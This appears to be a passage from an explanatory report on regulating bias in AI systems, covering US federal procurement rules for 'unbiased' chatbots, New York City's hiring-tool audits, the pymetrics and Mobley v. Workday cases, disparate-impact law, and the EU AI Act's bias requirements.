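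Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued guidance to implement the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) defines neutral models as "nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them. Under that wording, a company could keep a contested instruction if it disclosed it, and a slant the model picked up by accident might not break the rule.

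Agencies had to put these principles into new contracts and update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, a vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more can request the system prompt, details of content filters, and the results of bias tests such as paired political prompts. The contract should let the agency terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply it to them where feasible.

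Agencies have turned this into quite different obligations. Under a contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. That covers accidental slants as well as deliberate ones. Vendors have to test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and fix any serious bias at their own expense. If they don't, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract. Taken literally, the clause also protects false viewpoints, which would conflict with its requirement that the system be accurate.

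The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has drafted several versions of a clause for AI vendors. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of a forbidden dogma and required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that the June draft dropped the reference to DEI but required vendors to "ensure" compliance. The June draft also listed the ways a slant could enter a model, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts. It would let the government test a model without warning and keep its benchmarks secret unless the government used the results to act against the vendor.

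Companies objected that they could not promise this, especially when reselling someone else's model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a contractors' coalition saying that such firms "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

GSA largely gave way in its final clause. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies to contracts under which the government buys a language model or a product that substantially depends on one, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Vendors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users want facts or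 analysis. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and can suspend a model at any time. Four days after the clause took effect, Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported that the Defense Department had sent its purchasing officials a memo on the two principles.

By late 2026, agencies seem to have enforced these terms mostly by writing them into contracts. None appears to have publicly cancelled a contract because a model was politically biased. Anthropic lost federal business over a different dispute, in which it objected to letting the government use its models for any lawful purpose. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) reports that GSA removed the company from its contract programmes after the government designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation still stood in early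 September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

Supporters argue that people of every party pay for and rely on the systems federal agencies use, so an agency has good reason not to buy a chatbot that favours one party. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* links the order to concerns that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. Hall's finding that users perceive a left-wing slant gives those concerns some support, and Google's image generator showed that a company's social aims can override historical fact. The rules also apply only to what the government buys, so companies can sell whatever they like to everyone else.

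Critics doubt that the last point means much in practice. Route Fifty notes that the government's rules could influence the whole industry because it buys so much. Fortune (2025) observed that Anthropic published its test while the administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". However, the company had been reporting political-bias results since February 2025, before the order.

Other critics object that the terms are vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that the government should evaluate models for bias, but that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government purchasing, thinks GSA's retreat reflects how "unworkable" the requirement was, both technically and contractually. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center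 for Democracy & Technology considers the final clause much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but warns that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

The critics' objection to the terms is stronger than their objection to the aim. A buyer can reasonably ask for a chatbot that treats citizens of both parties alike, and the companies' own tests show that this can partly be measured. But those tests can give opposite results for the same answers, so a vendor that doesn't know which one the government will use cannot know whether its model complies. The order also singles out one side's ideology as the main danger, which makes it harder to trust an official to apply a secret benchmark neutrally. Publishing the test questions, the grading rules and the direction of any slant would answer much of this objection, though vendors could then train their models to pass. The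 government could reduce that risk by publishing the method and some example questions and withholding the rest. Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

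## Hiring software: what a bias audit shows

Federal agencies that buy chatbots have some freedom in how they test for slant, but New York City's rules on hiring software prescribe how to calculate bias. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from screening job applicants with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

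### The impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The invented tool that screened 200 applicants selected 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so group B's impact ratio is 0.5.

The city sets no pass mark, but since the 1970s American regulators have used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gap must also be too large to attribute to chance, which in practice means at least 1.96 times its standard error. In the example, the gap is 30 percentage points, or 4.3 times its standard error of about 7 points, and the tool fails both tests.

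But this tool is equally good at finding qualified people in both groups. Even a tool that never made a mistake would have the same ratio, because twice as many people in A are qualified. A lottery would have a ratio close to 1 but wouldn't help the employer identify who could do the job. The impact ratio is a version of demographic parity, so a low ratio is a reason to ask why the groups differ and whether "qualified" is defined correctly.

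The ratio does have the practical advantage that an employer can always count the people it selected. The employer usually can't measure equal opportunity directly, because it rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

In a worked example from *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. That share is 37.5% for white applicants and 64.2% for Hispanic applicants, which gives white applicants a ratio of 0.58. When the auditor combines race and sex, Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the law requires no particular action after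 a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

Ratios for small groups are unreliable. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures, but then nobody checks how the tool treats those groups.

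The required audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, which are central to the main American lawsuit over hiring software.

### How few employers published audits

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and others had 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers, and they found 18. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's definition, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as a person's judgement. An employer that gives a score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion can conclude that it needs no audit.

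The New York State comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the department mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits in which the department had found only one. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints. It can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

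Better call handling will have a limited effect, because an applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or decided that it didn't apply. The city would learn more by asking a sample of large employers which tools they use and how they use them.

### A tool that passed when the jobs were pooled

A properly conducted audit can also miss large racial gaps in a tool. Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers using online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

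The games measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics used the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job to train a model to distinguish them from random players in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The target variable was therefore resemblance to current employees, a proxy for being good at the job. The employer influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to use. The researchers had no data on whether recommended applicants did better work. As with the health-care score, comparing groups would not reveal a badly chosen target.

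Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and researchers at pymetrics had earlier reached a similar result. But American guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

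| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions that failed the four-fifths test | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if treated like the most-recommended group | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts include a correction for running hundreds of tests, some of which would fail by chance. Without it, 136 positions failed for Black applicants. With the correction, 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions failed for Black applicants, compared with 2 of 64 in sales. Very few positions failed for women or men as a whole.

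Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, explains the difference with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. This is probably only part of the explanation, since just four positions failed the test for white applicants. Pooling can hide a gap even when no job favours Black applicants, as in this invented example:

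| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 350 of 500 (70%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Finance jobs | 250 of 500 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 1.00 |

Black applicants do much worse in finance and no better in the warehouse, but slightly better overall. This is because most of them applied for warehouse work, where the tool recommends a larger share of all applicants. A gap in a few jobs can also disappear from the average when most other jobs have none.

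New York's rules allow this kind of pooling. The department's guidance lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different kinds of work. An employer that already uses the tool must contribute its own data, but its applicants may be a tiny fraction of the pooled data.

One reason to allow pooling is that a company that hires one accountant a year will never have enough applicants for a meaningful ratio, and could not otherwise test the tool on real applicants. This reason doesn't apply when a vendor has thousands of applicants for each kind of job. Auditors could publish the pooled figure along with a separate one for every job that has enough applicants. This would take little extra work because they already hold the data.

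The study has other limits. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to one of the four racial groups the researchers compared, and tools that read CVs may behave differently from tools based on games. The researchers also couldn't see whom the employers hired, though they think an applicant pymetrics did not recommend was very likely to be rejected. The study also doesn't show that anyone at pymetrics was careless. The company tried to remove bias from each model before using it, and it gave the researchers its data even though it could not veto what they published. Few vendors have done that, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage others.

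### When the same person fails everywhere

Comparing groups also doesn't show whether the same individuals keep being turned down. Because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, one poor performance could count against them at several companies. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions for each position were independent.

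For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The two datasets differ in several ways, including the kinds of jobs and the countries, so the comparison is only suggestive.

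The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so none would have been rejected by every employer. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions, applicants needed to apply for 25 to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, they would have needed only 10.

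Repeated rejection by a shared tool isn't obviously unfair. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning a shared algorithm by quick analogy with agriculture, where planting one crop lets one disease destroy everything. A tool that measures ability well should repeatedly reject people who lack it, and the human judgements it replaces were often erratic. The pymetrics data can't settle the question because they contain no independent measure of ability. But a mistake by a shared tool is worse for the applicant than a mistake by one recruiter, because the applicant can't escape it by applying elsewhere. That is a reason to demand better evidence of accuracy from a vendor that screens for hundreds of employers.

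### Mobley v. Workday

New York makes employers responsible for the audit, not the companies that build the tools. A lawsuit in California may make vendors liable as well. Many large companies use Workday's software to receive and screen applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it. *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook* (Dobson, 2026) reports that he was rejected every time, once within 55 minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a court opinion in the case, describes four other plaintiffs over 40 who say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and hardly ever got an interview.

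American employment law mainly covers employers, and Workday did not employ any of these people or decide whom to hire. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law, filed a brief supporting Mobley with three arguments for applying it to Workday anyway. Workday could count as an employment agency, because it assesses candidates and passes some of them on. It could be an indirect employer, because it controls whether an applicant reaches a person at the hiring company. Or it could be the employers' agent, because they gave it the power to reject people, and the law treats an employer's agents as employers.

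*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the judge ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer because it does screening its clients would otherwise do themselves. That reasoning is closest to the agent argument. The ruling does not release the clients from liability, but it makes sense to hold the vendor responsible too, since the vendor chooses the training method and the inputs, and an employer may have no way to inspect either.

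Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools don't make hiring decisions and that it tests its products rigorously. In a statement quoted by Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, it says that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". If the tools do leave out protected traits, that helps Workday against a claim of deliberate discrimination, but it doesn't show that the results are even. The health-care score left out race too. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, says that Workday's software counted signs of medical leave and treatment against her. An employment gap looks like a fact about qualifications, but illness is a common cause of such gaps.

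In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), and Workday can later ask the court to reconsider whether so many people belong in one case. Court filings say that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure includes applicants of every age and rejections for any reason, so it measures how widely the software was used, not how much discrimination occurred.

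On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims the plaintiffs had added under California's discrimination law. Workday had argued that the law doesn't protect people outside the state applying for jobs outside it. Lin disagreed because, as HR Dive reports, Workday had not disputed that it designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. If that reasoning stands, a state's law could cover applicants nationwide when the vendor is based in that state. Lin also let the disability claim proceed but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

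The most recent ruling came on 6 July 2026. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately against her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. All these rulings are about which claims may continue, and none decides whether Workday's tools discriminate.

The plaintiffs will have to prove that without some of the best evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May 2026 that lets Workday withhold its bias-testing data. The court found that the data were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected them and used the results in their legal work. A reasonable argument for the ruling is that companies might test less if every bad result could end up in court. But the ruling also gives vendors a reason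 to have lawyers run their tests, and it lets Workday tell the public that it tests rigorously when outsiders cannot check the results.

### Disparate impact and its critics

Many of the surviving claims depend on disparate impact, so the plaintiffs need not prove that Workday meant to discriminate. Under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, the applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as a test, selects one group at a substantially lower rate. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

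The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step. In the example with 200 applicants, group B's ratio of 0.5 would probably be enough to start a case. But if the label "qualified" is sound, the employer has a good defence, and no accurate tool would produce a much higher ratio. The applicant would have to challenge the label, for example by showing that the employer required a degree for work that people without one do equally well.

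Software makes it easier to look for alternatives, because a developer can train many models on the same data and compare them. Suppose the most accurate model makes the right decision about 81% of applicants and has an impact ratio of 0.70, while another is right about 80% and has a ratio of 0.86. The second would make 100 more mistakes per 10,000 applicants but leave a much smaller gap between groups. Whether the second model meets "the same need" is a value judgement that further testing of the two models cannot settle. Outsiders would also find it hard to identify such a model. Bommasani and colleagues could not say whether pymetrics had a less discriminatory option, because they could not see how it developed its models, and a rejected applicant usually knows far less than they did.

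Until recently, the federal government would often help. In the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), nine agencies promised to apply existing laws to automated systems, and the EEOC pointed to its guidance on how hiring software can cause disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact liability a low priority (Executive Order 14281). That September, the EEOC moved to close its pending complaints based only on disparate impact. The EEOC, which had supported Mobley in court, would therefore be unlikely to pursue a similar complaint today.

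The order did not change Title VII. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and only Congress can remove it. People can still sue, as Mobley has, and states can enforce their own laws. But few rejected applicants can afford years of litigation against a large company, and most never learn that a tool treated their group differently.

Supporters of the retreat argue that disparate impact pushes employers to discriminate. The easiest way for an employer to guard against a lawsuit, they say, is to adjust its selections until the ratios look right, which means treating individuals according to their race. They also object to blaming an employer for a gap it did not create. If schools have failed one group, they argue, its members will score lower on an accurate reading test, and that isn't the fault of whoever gave the test.

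Opponents reply that the law already allows for this, because an employer can keep a test that measures something the job requires. They also point out that intent is a poor standard for software. Nobody appears to have wanted the pymetrics models to recommend fewer Black applicants for some jobs, and the company was trying to prevent it. If only deliberate discrimination counts, no one has a legal reason to find such a gap or close it. Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on the Right to a Fair Algorithm* (2026) summarises Duha Ali's argument that disparate impact is one of the few ways to enforce the fairness principles that companies and international bodies have adopted voluntarily.

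The objection that enforcement pushes employers to adjust selections by race is serious, but it applies most strongly to enforcement that checks only the ratio. If regulators also asked whether the test predicts performance and whether a better test exists, employers would have a reason to improve their tests. Abandoning the cases altogether removes the pressure to find out whether the tool works along with the pressure to adjust the numbers.

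### The European rules

In the European Union, developers of hiring software will have to check for bias even if no one has complained. The AI Act classes such software as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, examine them for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps against any they find. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity, to detect bias. That addresses a problem in the pymetrics study, where most applicants' race was unknown.

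As originally passed, the Act applied these duties to hiring systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. Companies that started preparing for the original date had no agreed method for testing bias.

Article 10 doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. That guidance will come from prEN 18283, a draft standard that European standards bodies opened for comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes it, a developer must first identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That list includes age and disability, so a European test should cover the kinds of discrimination Mobley alleges, which a New York audit would miss. The developer must record the measure it chooses for each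 risk, its reasons, and the tolerances it sets before testing in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

The draft also reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring a test to show that the system is acceptable. When regulators apply the four-fifths test, they don't treat a gap among very few applicants as significant, so it doesn't count against the tool. Under the European draft, a developer with very few applicants should not be able to claim success, because it hasn't shown that the gap is small. The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output but only recommends testing real-world results. A developer could therefore meet the standard without learning that recruiters ignore the system's recommendations for one group more often than for another.

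Napolitano complains that companies still decide what "fair" means, and that only they and the authorities see the bias profile. Most hiring systems also need no outside assessment before use, and a developer can declare that its system isn't high-risk. Much as in New York, the companies a rule would restrict have a large say in whether it applies.

The case for letting context determine the fairness measure is that no single measure suits every job. A warehouse that trains all its recruits might reasonably aim for equal selection rates, since nearly any applicant could learn the work. A hospital hiring surgeons has more reason to care that recommendations are equally reliable for every group. New York's fixed measure, the impact ratio, makes it easy to compare companies, but when a larger share of one group is qualified, random selection scores better than an accurate tool. If the EU had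 required the impact ratio for everything from hiring to credit, every system would have been judged by a measure with this weakness.

This is a good argument against choosing one measure for everybody, but it doesn't justify letting the developer choose in private. A developer usually has some idea of how its tool will perform before the formal test. The developer of the tool in the 200-applicant example could choose equal opportunity, set a tolerance of five percentage points and pass with no gap. With equal selection rates, it would miss the same tolerance by 25 points. If the developer sets the tolerance in advance, it can't move the limit afterwards, but it can still choose the measure it expects to pass.

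Requiring a justification helps only if someone whose interests differ from the developer's can read it. Europe could keep letting developers choose the fairness measure and add a duty to publish like New York's. A short public summary would give the measure, the reason for it, the tolerance and the result for each kind of job, without revealing much about how the model works. A rejected applicant could then see that the developer had aimed for equal opportunity instead of equal selection rates, and could argue to a regulator that this was the wrong choice for the job.
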